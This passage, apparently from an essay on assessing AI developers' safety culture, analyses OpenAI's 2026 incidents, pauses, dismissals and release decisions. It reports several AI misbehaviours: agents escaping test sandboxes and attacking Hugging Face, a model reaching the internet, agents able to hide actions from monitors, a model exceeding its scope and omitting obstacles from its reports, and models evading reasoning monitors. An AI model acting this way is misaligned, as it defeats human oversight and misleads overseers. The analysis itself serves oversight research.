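Answering on the merits means responding to the reason given rather than to the speaker's seniority, loyalty or supposed motives. The assessor doesn't have to decide whether the answer was right. Much of this overlaps with Navaie's norms, which include recording hypotheses in advance and exposing claims to hostile challenge, but here the assessor applies these demands to claims of danger as well as claims of safety.

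The test is limited when no experiment could soon settle a doubt, such as whether machines more capable than any yet built would escape control. In those cases the assessor can ask only whether the organization identified some smaller observation that would shift its view. A developer can treat doubts equally and still reasonably spend longer on one that involves many lives than on one that involves a delayed product, provided it applies that rule to everyone's doubts and sets it before knowing who will raise them.

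### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a useful case because OpenAI staff had several chances to question what they saw. OpenAI described these chances on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report. The agents involved were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, in environments that were supposed to isolate them.

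At least three assumptions went unchecked. One was that the isolation would hold. OpenAI had tested the environments, but a package service inside them had unknown flaws. Another was that internal tests could do without the safeguards that protect customers. OpenAI already used software to monitor the models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but it did not monitor these tests. The third was that the tasks were worth attempting. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The evaluation nonprofit METR, whose investigators spent six days at OpenAI, found that ExploitGym's developers had unintentionally included impossible tasks, which mattered a great deal in the incident.

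Staff also had warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run and to the same kind of message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over the package service. They closed the known routes and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders handling that response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of activity that began the day after the tests resumed.

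People noticed departures from the normal state in May, June and July, and each time they recognized that something was wrong because they shared a standard that agents should be isolated. They were weaker at doubting their own assumptions. The July repairs treated the problem as a security flaw, and OpenAI says the wider implications for containment and alignment were not yet understood. A questioning organization would have asked what else it had been wrong about if agents could get out once, and waited for an answer before resuming.

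An assessor should still be fair to the people on call in June, who did not know what would happen in July. A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so the first alert may have seemed like the test working as planned. The unauthorized message board is harder to explain that way. The assessor would want to know the reasons the on-call staff gave, whether they knew about the May observations, and whether they believed they had the authority to stop the run.

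OpenAI judges its own response slightly differently in the two documents. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the shorter account says that they "should have". Only the second wording admits a failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

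Outsiders have not checked this part of the story. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) excludes OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies, and METR's investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication. They do report one episode in OpenAI's favour, in which the company answered doubts on their merits. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. When the investigators questioned how it had assembled their data, it invited them back, and when they then pointed out that the data were incomplete, it invited them a third time and supplied a fuller set. However, METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with companies and that it tried not to discourage them from inviting investigators.

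OpenAI paused some training after the incident and announced changes to how staff respond to warnings. It is writing rules on which signs of misbehaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It now requires monitoring whenever its most capable models use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On the four questions, OpenAI had written down what it expected when it configured the tests, but it needed clearer rules on what should change its mind.

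Most of these changes help people notice departures sooner. Fewer help them question what they expect, though OpenAI also plans automated attacks on its own environments and audits to find kinds of misbehaviour that its tests do not cover. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That claim deserves some doubt, because OpenAI also says it used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour. How staff respond to the next warning that looks different from this one will be a better test.

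### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation. All three had argued that companies should avoid designs that make a model's reasoning harder for people to read. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which the Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

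OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), its research leaders said an investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described publicly. They said the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the app Signal, which some of the researchers had used to message an outside safety researcher, but that this was not the only reason for the decision.

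The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. Balesni says he had permission to discuss his proposal with the outside researcher and had removed company secrets from it. Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. The spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. All three believe the real reason they were fired was their work on safety.

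An assessor can infer that OpenAI tolerated open criticism for some time. Balesni had taken his proposal to a senior executive and a board member. According to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, Korbak wrote publicly on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

The assessor cannot infer the motive for the dismissals from their timing, which fits both accounts because they followed months of criticism and also an investigation into a press leak in early September. The fact that all three worked on safety also proves little. People whose job includes talking to outsiders have more chances to break confidentiality rules, so even fair enforcement would affect them more often. The assessor would learn more from how OpenAI treated employees who used Signal in the same way but had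 not criticized the company. The researchers' account would become more likely if those employees kept their jobs, and OpenAI's would if it had also dismissed people for similar breaches unrelated to safety.

A dismissal's effect on other staff is separate from its motive. The NRC expects an organization to investigate every claim of retaliation and to limit any chilling effect, in which other staff become afraid to speak up. Even a justified dismissal can have that effect. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organizations or to raise concerns. He is an interested party reporting what others told him, but an assessor can check his claim by comparing how many concerns staff raised and how often they contacted outside organizations before and after the dismissals. The assessor could also ask a random sample of staff what they may tell METR. If their answers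 conflict, the policy isn't clear in practice. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR except for certain categories, such as model designs, which at least gives them a rule to follow.

Random selection of the staff to be interviewed may be hard to arrange. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases the company can choose which staff the assessors speak to. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that one of the four, Apollo Research, cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. These assessments are mainly about models, where such terms do less harm. In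 an assessment of safety culture, an employee afraid to speak would be unlikely to talk freely to an assessor under the same terms.

An assessor can more easily trace what happened to the doubt itself. OpenAI says it agrees that keeping models' reasoning readable requires a commitment from the whole industry, including itself, so an assessor can check whether its later designs keep that reasoning readable. The assessor should record how the company responded to a warning separately from how it treated the person who gave the warning, because a company can do well on one and badly on the other.

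### How questioning goes wrong

Questioning can become a ritual, like the audits and documentation that *Unsafe at any AUC* criticizes. In Navaie's pilot study of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. This suggests how ritual questioning can look in research, though only as an illustration, because the sample is tiny and Navaie coded it alone. At a developer, the visible sign is a log of questions and answers in which no question has ever delayed a launch, changed a plan or led to another test.

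An organization may reward doubt in only one direction even if its log shows that some questions change plans. Managers might promote people who find new dangers and dismiss as unserious anyone who calls a danger exaggerated, or they might do the opposite as a launch approaches. Staff soon learn which doubts help their careers. A gap between what they say privately and what they say on the record is a sign of this. If an anonymous survey finds both kinds of doubt among staff but the meeting minutes contain only one, people are keeping the other to themselves.

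Hiring people who think alike can prevent disagreement even if nobody suppresses it. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 30% chance of missing a flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. If they share the same training and the same blind spot, it could be as high as 30%, and the extra four reviewers add nothing. This problem is visible when a review team's members come from the same few employers and courses, and their written predictions before a test are nearly identical. In an essay quoted by Mowshowitz, David Robinson, the former OpenAI employee who wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants, wrote that, as far as he knew, in three and a half years there he never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI agreed in reply that professional safety engineering from other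 fields was not well enough established in AI. Hiring people with that experience would bring in different ways of questioning claims, provided the developer lets them challenge its claims of danger as well as its claims of safety.

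## Judging conservative decision-making

The NRC's rule that staff must show that an action is safe before taking it works at a reactor because stopping puts the plant in a condition that engineers understand. The chain reaction ends, pumps carry away the decay heat, and the operator can leave the fuel in that state for months. The company loses income and grid operators have to find power elsewhere, but engineers who disagree about a gauge reading can agree that the plant is safer shut down.

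A fallback state is a condition in which people can stop while they investigate a disputed hazard. It has to be tolerable on every defensible view of that hazard, because otherwise people who disagree about it could not agree to stop there. If half the engineers at a plant believed that shutdowns caused accidents, telling them to make the cautious choice would not settle whether to shut down.

### What a developer can fall back on

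An AI developer can stop at several points, and each leaves a different situation behind.

| What the developer stops | What remains | Harm that stopping may do |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | A saved copy of the model, which takes no action until someone restarts it | Delay, which a rival may use |
| Tests and internal work | The same copy, with fewer results about it | Safety researchers lose their experiments too |
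| A planned release | Customers keep the older model | People go without whatever the new one does better |
| A model already on sale | Customers have to replace it in their own products | Disruption, perhaps sudden |
| Published weights | Copies that the developer cannot reach | None, because the developer has no way to stop them |

Of an AI developer's decisions, halting a training run is the most like shutting down a reactor. The developer must still guard the saved model against theft, as a reactor's operator must still cool the fuel, but the model does nothing in the meantime. The comparison weakens as a model nears release, because some people then expect to benefit from it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman write that AI is already speeding up scientific discovery, helping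 to find treatments and strengthening defences against cyberattacks. If they are right, a delay can lead to deaths, although nobody will be able to identify which people died because of it.

The usual reply, that people can have the benefits later but cannot undo a catastrophe, holds for most benefits but not when a patient dies waiting. An assessor can ask, for example, which people the new model would help and whether the older one already does most of the same work.

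### The competitor argument

The other objection to holding back a model is that the public may still face the same hazard, slightly later and from a less careful rival, as when one developer pauses alone. The careful developer will meanwhile have lost revenue, staff and influence over regulation, so it concludes that going ahead is the cautious choice.

Anthropic relied on a version of this argument when it dropped its pledge to pause. OpenAI has also cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing its own training in September, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

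Every competitor can argue that holding back would hand the lead to someone less careful. If five developers all say this, the least careful of them is wrong, and if each claims to be the most careful, at least four are wrong. All five would still go ahead, and an assessor who accepted the argument at face value would have to excuse them all.

The argument also works only if holding back would change the outcome. If the rival will release a dangerous model anyway, the careful developer's release may just add a second one. The developer needs a reason to think its release would prevent the rival's or reduce the damage, perhaps because security teams could use the better model to fix flaws before the rival's arrived.

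A claim that any company could make may still be true of one of them, so an assessor should ask for evidence. The assessor can ask how the developer estimated its lead, what it did for safety with the lead it had last year, and whether it has offered to stop if its rivals stop. A developer that would stop if not for its rivals should be willing to make that offer.

OpenAI came close to making it on 30 November, when, according to Anews, the company proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities. Developers would show that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would concern how reliably they can monitor a model's behaviour. This would put the burden of proof where the NRC puts it, but only if other developers agree. An assessor would still need to know what OpenAI will do until then.

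### One release under three decision rules

Even when a developer has no rivals, people can disagree about which choice is cautious. In an invented example, some experts think a finished model would give real help to people planning a disaster, while others think it is hardly more dangerous than earlier models. The developer can release the model to everyone, hold it back, or release it in stages, beginning with a few vetted customers.

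The table gives the harm from each choice in arbitrary units. Holding back scores 20 on the severe view because a rival may release something similar, and 15 on the mild view because people go without a useful tool. Regret is the harm from a choice minus the harm from the best choice on the same view.

| Choice | Harm, severe view | Harm, mild view | Worst case | Regret, severe view | Regret, mild view | Greatest regret |
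|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | 5 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Hold back | 20 | 15 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Staged release | 28 | 8 | 28 | 8 | 3 | 8 |

One rule is to choose the lowest expected harm, which is the average of the two harms weighted by how likely each view is. Let *p* be the probability that the severe view is right:

Release: 100*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 + 95*p*

Hold back: 20*p* + 15(1 − *p*) = 15 + 5*p*

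Staged release: 28*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 8 + 20*p*

Full release and staged release have equal expected harm when 5 + 95*p* = 8 + 20*p*, so *p* = 3/75 = 0.04. Staged release and holding back have equal expected harm when 8 + 20*p* = 15 + 5*p*, so *p* = 7/15, or about 0.47. A developer following the rule would therefore release fully when *p* is below 0.04, stage the release when *p* is between 0.04 and about 0.47, and hold back when *p* is higher. At *p* = 0.2, the expected harm is 24 for full release, 12 for staged release and 16 for holding back.

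Under another rule, minimax, the developer considers only the worst case for each choice and picks the one with the smallest loss. This means holding the model back, where the worst-case loss is 20. Under minimax regret, the developer picks the choice whose greatest regret is smallest, which is releasing the model in stages, with a greatest regret of 8.

Each rule has a weakness. Expected harm needs a value for *p*, which the experts dispute. Minimax ignores *p* and would require holding the model back even if the severe view had one chance in a million of being right. Regret depends on which options are listed, since each choice is measured against the best of the others.

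Small changes to the figures for holding back can make the rules agree. If holding back did only 2 units of harm on either view, every rule would favour it over both alternatives, and nobody would need to estimate *p*. A shift manager with a reliable shutdown is in roughly this position. The competitor argument is in effect a claim that a rival's likely behaviour raises the harm of holding back on the severe view. If that harm rose from 20 to 30, staged release would do less harm than holding back on both views, and no rule would recommend holding back.

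The options a developer considers matter under every rule. A developer that never considered staged release would switch from releasing to holding back at *p* = 0.11, where those two choices have equal expected harm. On either side of that point, staged release would have lower expected harm than the developer's choice.

The developer could also test which view is right before deciding. If the test were fully reliable, the developer would hold the model back if the severe view proved right and release it if the mild view did. At *p* = 0.2, expected harm would be 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8, compared with 12 for staged release. Testing is therefore worthwhile if the delay causes less than 4 units of harm. That limit is lower if the test may mislead.

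So people can't say which choice is "conservative" until they have settled which hazards to count, how large the harms are and which decision rule to use. A developer that released the model in this example and one that held it back could both say they had been cautious, and an assessor would have to take a position on all three before contradicting either.

### What an assessor can still judge

Assessors can judge whether a developer set its limits before it knew the results, whatever their views on risk. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox, an isolated test environment, in 1.5% of test runs. People who decide what rate is acceptable after seeing that result will be tempted to choose a limit the model meets, such as 2%. A dated record of the limit, with the name of whoever could change it, lets an assessor check whether the limit came first.

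The margin for error is the gap between the limit and the highest rate the evidence can't rule out. Suppose the limit is 2% and a model tries to escape in 3 of 200 runs, which is 1.5%. With so few runs, the upper bound on the true rate is close to 4% at 95% confidence. With 45 attempts in 3,000 runs, the observed rate is still 1.5%, but the upper bound falls just under 2%. A cautious developer compares the upper bound with its limit and leaves further room in case the model behaves differently outside the test.

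Reversibility is how quickly and fully the developer could undo a decision. A developer can end a pause the next morning and withdraw a model from its own servers within hours, but it can never recall published weights. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI has built a central system called Control Room that monitors its models' tasks and can stop them. An assessor should ask when the developer last used such a control in a drill and how long it took.

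An assessor can find out who bears the burden of proof by looking at what happens when nobody knows the answer or nobody responds. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. According to Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an account in the Chinese financial press, another team member writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each have a veto. Bu also reports that the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

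Under these guidelines, one person with doubts can stop a run, but all the reviewers must accept it before it continues, much as the NRC would want. The guidelines apply only to RL training, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, and not to decisions about using or releasing the finished model. An assessor should check whether anyone has used the veto and, if so, how that person fared at their next pay review.

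### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models several times in 2026, which makes it the best available case for trying out these questions.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | Why | How it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Research runs of frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face break-in | One workload at a time, under tighter controls |
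| August | RL training of its latest models intended for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | The break-in, and early signs of dangerous hacking ability in a new model, Astra | After strengthening and attacking its own test environments |
| 20 September to 1 October | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | A model in training got onto the internet and reached an outside chatbot | With no live internet access |

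The decision about Astra was the most clearly conservative. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed Astra's development because its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, required this. So a limit existed before the result, and uncertainty was enough to trigger it. More than three weeks later, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that further evidence showed that Astra did meet the threshold. The August decision would have been just as sound if that evidence had shown that Astra did not meet it.

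OpenAI said that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its wider monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing used by the work it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Many runs stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, with priority given to safety research. Such expense and delays don't prove that a precaution works, but they make it harder to dismiss as publicity.

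The September pause is harder to judge, because the important decision was when to end it. During the 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found flaws in almost all of the few services it had left connected after the July incident, for purposes such as logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened its networks and cut off internet access during training. In early July, by contrast, its staff had restarted tests within two days. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, says OpenAI's nonprofit must answer for decisions including how quickly staff resumed work after partial repairs.

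OpenAI's evidence for resuming in October was better, but it did not show that containment was secure. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Routes that take more effort may still exist, as may routes that the testing missed. Cutting off the internet provides some protection against both, and OpenAI can reverse that choice later without losing much.

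Outsiders had no chance to question the restart, because OpenAI announced it only three weeks later, in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, had reported several new weaknesses from an earlier review. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

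Training restarted on 1 October, three days after OpenAI said that such runs should require safety documents. The company said it was still working towards full safety cases, and that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. An assessor should therefore ask to see the dissent report and whatever document supported the restart. The assessor should check whether staff wrote both before the decision, which would show that the guidelines already had some force, or afterwards, to justify a decision the company had already made.

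### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the released Astra model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the update was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Holding back a finished product in a close commercial race is evidence of restraint, but it is weaker evidence about safety culture. Customers also dislike a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so a company that cared only about its reputation might have made the same decision.

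OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. In its safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That is close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. But because the comparison is with GPT-6, GPT-6.2 could still report its work more fully than the shelved model did.

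The assessor needs to know whether OpenAI had a written limit for this fault, and whether the same limit applied to GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2. If it did and only GPT-6.2 met it, then shelving GPT-6.1 and releasing GPT-6.2 were both consistent with caution. If the limit changed between September and November, the shelving amounted to a seven-week delay. Bloomberg notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut. That timing is a reason to check the dates on the documents, but it is not evidence of a motive.

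Some of the other evidence favours OpenAI. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code on target software in 53.5% of attempts in one internal hacking test, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, and that OpenAI responded by tightening its default limits on hacking requests. The company accepts that this makes the model less useful for some legitimate security work, but it chose a stricter limit than its customers wanted to gain a margin for error. However, the model also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both changes make a good test score weaker evidence of good behaviour in use than it was for GPT-6.

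OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the release, describes the company's general approach. A model now needs a safety review to advance from research to internal use, and another before release. For each review, an assessor can ask what evidence the reviewers had and whether they could have said no.

### The dispute over iterative deployment

OpenAI has long learned about its models by releasing them, watching what goes wrong and correcting it in the next version, a practice it calls iterative deployment. David Robinson criticized the practice in his resignation essay, published in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. Asianet Newsable quotes him as writing that it "guarantees periodic failures". He argued that companies may no longer be able to risk learning from mistakes after the fact, and that if so, "the time for trial and error is over".

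Robinson said in an NPR interview, published by WBOI as *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), that the method had worked well for chatbots. But he thought that agents that act in the world need far more rigour and redundancy, and that OpenAI was not close to providing them.

*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a company spokesperson responded by telling Bloomberg that OpenAI was tightening the security of its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. The company also said it was making sure that its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. None of this directly answers Robinson's complaint about trial and error, though the last promise would limit the damage an error could do.

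Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange about iterative deployment itself. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI and led the auditing proposal described earlier, said he regretted helping to spread the idea. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon replied that iterative deployment had been "a massive success", and that if AI has now become too dangerous to scale much further, people learned this through iterative deployment. Brundage answered that people use the term for very different things. He did not regret getting some real-world experience, but he objected to the "license to sloppiness" the term had given.

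Roon's point has some merit, because years of public use have exposed flaws that no laboratory predicted. But the Hugging Face break-in and the September escape happened during testing and training, not in products that OpenAI had released. A company that tested its models just as hard but released them later could have learned the same lessons. The break-in also harmed another company.

Brundage offered a more precise test: companies should learn from experience what they cannot learn any other way, but they are at fault if they ship a product with known flaws only to release it sooner. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the question is what OpenAI will learn about omitted obstacles from customers' use that its own staff could not have found out. OpenAI says it is investigating the cause. Release may help if the investigation depends on seeing the model do many kinds of real work, but if staff can reproduce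 the fault in the office, OpenAI needs another justification for the release.

Some alignment researchers defend learning by iteration for a different reason. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Jan Leike of Anthropic argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would suffice, says people can fail at alignment many times and still recover, because progress has been smooth and no single new model will give its owner a decisive advantage. Both arguments assume that each failure will be small enough to survive and visible enough to learn from. An assessor can't determine whether that will remain true, but can ask the developer what it would treat as a sign that the assumption has stopped holding.

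### Alignment as an unsolved science problem

In his essay, Robinson asks AI companies to borrow safety expertise from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and he also wants new science before anyone builds significantly more capable systems. These two requests are harder to reconcile than they seem. In a later interview, which Mowshowitz quotes, Robinson said alignment is a science problem and not an engineering problem: "we don't know how".

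Nuclear engineering can help with the parts of the problem that people understand. Robinson gave NPR the example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. Other checks catch the error, so one person's mistake doesn't bring down a plane. An AI developer can use the same kind of redundancy against a misconfigured server or an alert that nobody reads, and much of what OpenAI changed after July adds such redundancy.

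Redundancy gives less protection against a system that looks for ways around it. In aviation, a tired mechanic and a tired inspector make their mistakes separately, and neither intends harm. OpenAI's red-teaming agents exploited weaknesses in combination, escaping sandboxes, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. Several barriers that each rarely fail by accident may all fail together if the same agent can study them one after another.

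The missing science also affects what counts as evidence of safety. Robinson warned, as Engadget reports, that a model may recognize an alignment test, aim for a good score and then behave differently in use. Engineers can show that a pump works by running it, because a pump doesn't change its behaviour when it is being tested. If a developer cannot rule out that its model does, it has to base its case for safety mainly on what the model can access.

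OpenAI says much the same about its research stage, where it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". As a model moves towards release and gains wider access, the company depends more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. Isolation and monitoring, the parts of the case that nuclear practice can strengthen most, therefore matter most during training. Once the public has the model, the case depends more on alignment, which still needs new science.

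Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, originally written for his colleagues at Anthropic, judges most current models to be fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. If he is right, a developer could make a reasonable case for releasing a model much like its last one, but would have a much weaker case for training one that is far more capable.

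Reactor designers face a similar limit when a proposed plant goes beyond their data. They can run experiments to get the missing data, and nobody expects them to build the plant first. If Robinson is right, a conservative AI developer would likewise set a ceiling on capability and raise it only as the science improves. OpenAI accepts this principle when it promises not to let its models' capabilities exceed its ability to manage them. OpenAI and Robinson disagree about whether anyone can yet identify that point, and an assessor can ask the company to show how it would do so.

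## Testing whether an assessment encodes one faction's views

Suppose an assessor reports that a developer has a weak questioning attitude. The developer's head of research replies that the staff have thought hard about losing control of AI and consider it unlikely. The assessor could record this as a disagreement about the hazard, but one who fears loss of control will be tempted to treat it as further proof of complacency.

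A faction is a group of people who share a view of risk and act together to have it adopted. Critics can raise a serious objection if a faction writes the scoring guide for a culture assessment. When the faction argues in public that developers should fear some hazard more, listeners know they are hearing an opinion. In the assessment, the same opinion is presented as a finding about a company's character. The company can't easily dispute that finding, because denying a danger can look complacent. If regulators, insurers or customers then act on the scores, the faction gets its way without persuading anyone who disagreed.

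Assessors can encode one faction's views in good faith, since people who believe in a hazard will see recklessness wherever others ignore it. Any faction can do this. Someone who thinks secrecy is the main danger could mark a developer down for withholding its model's weights and call that a failure of safety culture.

### Why groups choose different dangers

Nobody can guard against every danger, so people have to choose. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that groups do much of the choosing. Their book *Risk and Culture* (1982) is mainly about the American environmental movement. According to The New York Review of Books, they argue that a campaign group needs a cause that helps hold it together, so groups with different internal structures notice different risks. A volunteer group can't keep its members with salaries, and does better with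 a large danger that outsiders have caused. Big companies and government departments, which the book calls the "center", depend on things staying as they are.

Douglas and Wildavsky called one chapter "The Center is Complacent" and the next "The Border is Alarmed". Complacency is also what a questioning attitude is supposed to prevent, so an assessor who finds a large company complacent may be describing its position in society as well as its habits.

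The book also sorts risk problems by whether people know the facts and whether they agree on what they want.

| | People agree on what they want | People disagree on what they want |
|---|---|---|
| The facts are certain | A technical problem: calculate | A conflict: discuss or coerce |
| The facts are uncertain | A lack of information: do research | Both problems at once: a question mark |

Douglas and Wildavsky themselves put the question mark in the corner where neither research nor negotiation is enough by itself. Most disputes about frontier AI belong in that corner.

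This theory explains why people hold a belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. Asbestos killed people whether or not the campaign against it held a group together. The theory also applies to the assessor's critics, because they too have groups to hold together.

The sociologist Susan Silbey had almost the opposite suspicion in *Taming Prometheus* (2009). She reviewed popular and academic writing, in which references to safety culture had more than quadrupled between 2000 and 2007. She argues that people who use culture both to explain accidents and to prevent them hide the conflicting interests and unequal power inside organizations. They often examine the attitudes of the workers with the least authority. They also present dangerous technologies as manageable, when another option would be to do without them.

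Silbey writes that from the late nineteenth century, regulation, insurance and workers' compensation spread the cost of industrial accidents and gave firms reasons to prevent them. American fire insurers, for instance, set up a laboratory to test electrical equipment. She says that interest in safety culture grew after decades of attacks on this system, and that it moves responsibility back towards individuals. Ten years later, in *How safety culture can make us think*, Le Coze (2019) called the concept highly promoted but contentious.

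Silbey's argument implies that a culture assessment could encode the developers' own view that people should build this technology and that careful staff can keep it safe. Someone who wants a ban on superintelligent AI could see a good culture score as a licence to continue. Both sides may therefore accuse assessors of bias, which doesn't prove that the assessors are neutral. Silbey's work suggests a better way to examine a case like OpenAI's handling of the June alert. An assessor would ask who had decided what the on-call staff were allowed to stop, rather than grade their attitude.

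### Where a risk view can enter

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* is the best-known public rating of AI developers' safety practices. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies from A+ to F in six domains. The Index covers much more than culture, and the institute says its method may undervalue culture because it is hard to measure. The institute publishes its evidence and grading scales, so anyone can look for places where a particular view of AI risk might have influenced the grades.

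The list of hazards is one such place. Four of the Index's 37 indicators make up a domain called existential safety. The institute says it included the domain because leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address strategies for existential risk and prominent researchers consider such planning urgent. Another indicator records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. The institute organized that statement itself. The indicator gives a company no credit for considering a ban and concluding that it would be harmful.

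Still, the list is broader than a critic might expect. It has nine indicators on current harms, including new ones on military use and companies' responses to serious incidents. One grader complained that developers define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and are "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)".

The choice of assessors matters as much as the list. One of the seven graders, David Krueger, initiated a well-known 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The Future of Life Institute quotes him on its web page calling the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous". The panel also includes Sneha Revanur, whose organization has campaigned against algorithmic bias, and Tegan Maharaj, who studies ecological risk. None of the published biographies mentions experience in aviation, nuclear or hospital safety. The institute says it chose people without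 conflicts of interest, but it is much easier to check whether graders own shares in a developer than whether their public positions would make them embarrassed to give a good score.

The obvious remedy for a one-sided assessment is to include more kinds of people on the panel. They would help it notice more hazards, but they would also bring their own views of risk. Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, describes opposing camps of "AI doomers" and "AI ethicists". Vykhrest, who worked on safety at TikTok, argues that technical experts miss risks that are obvious to people who have lived with the vulnerabilities involved. She would involve those people from the earliest stages of design.

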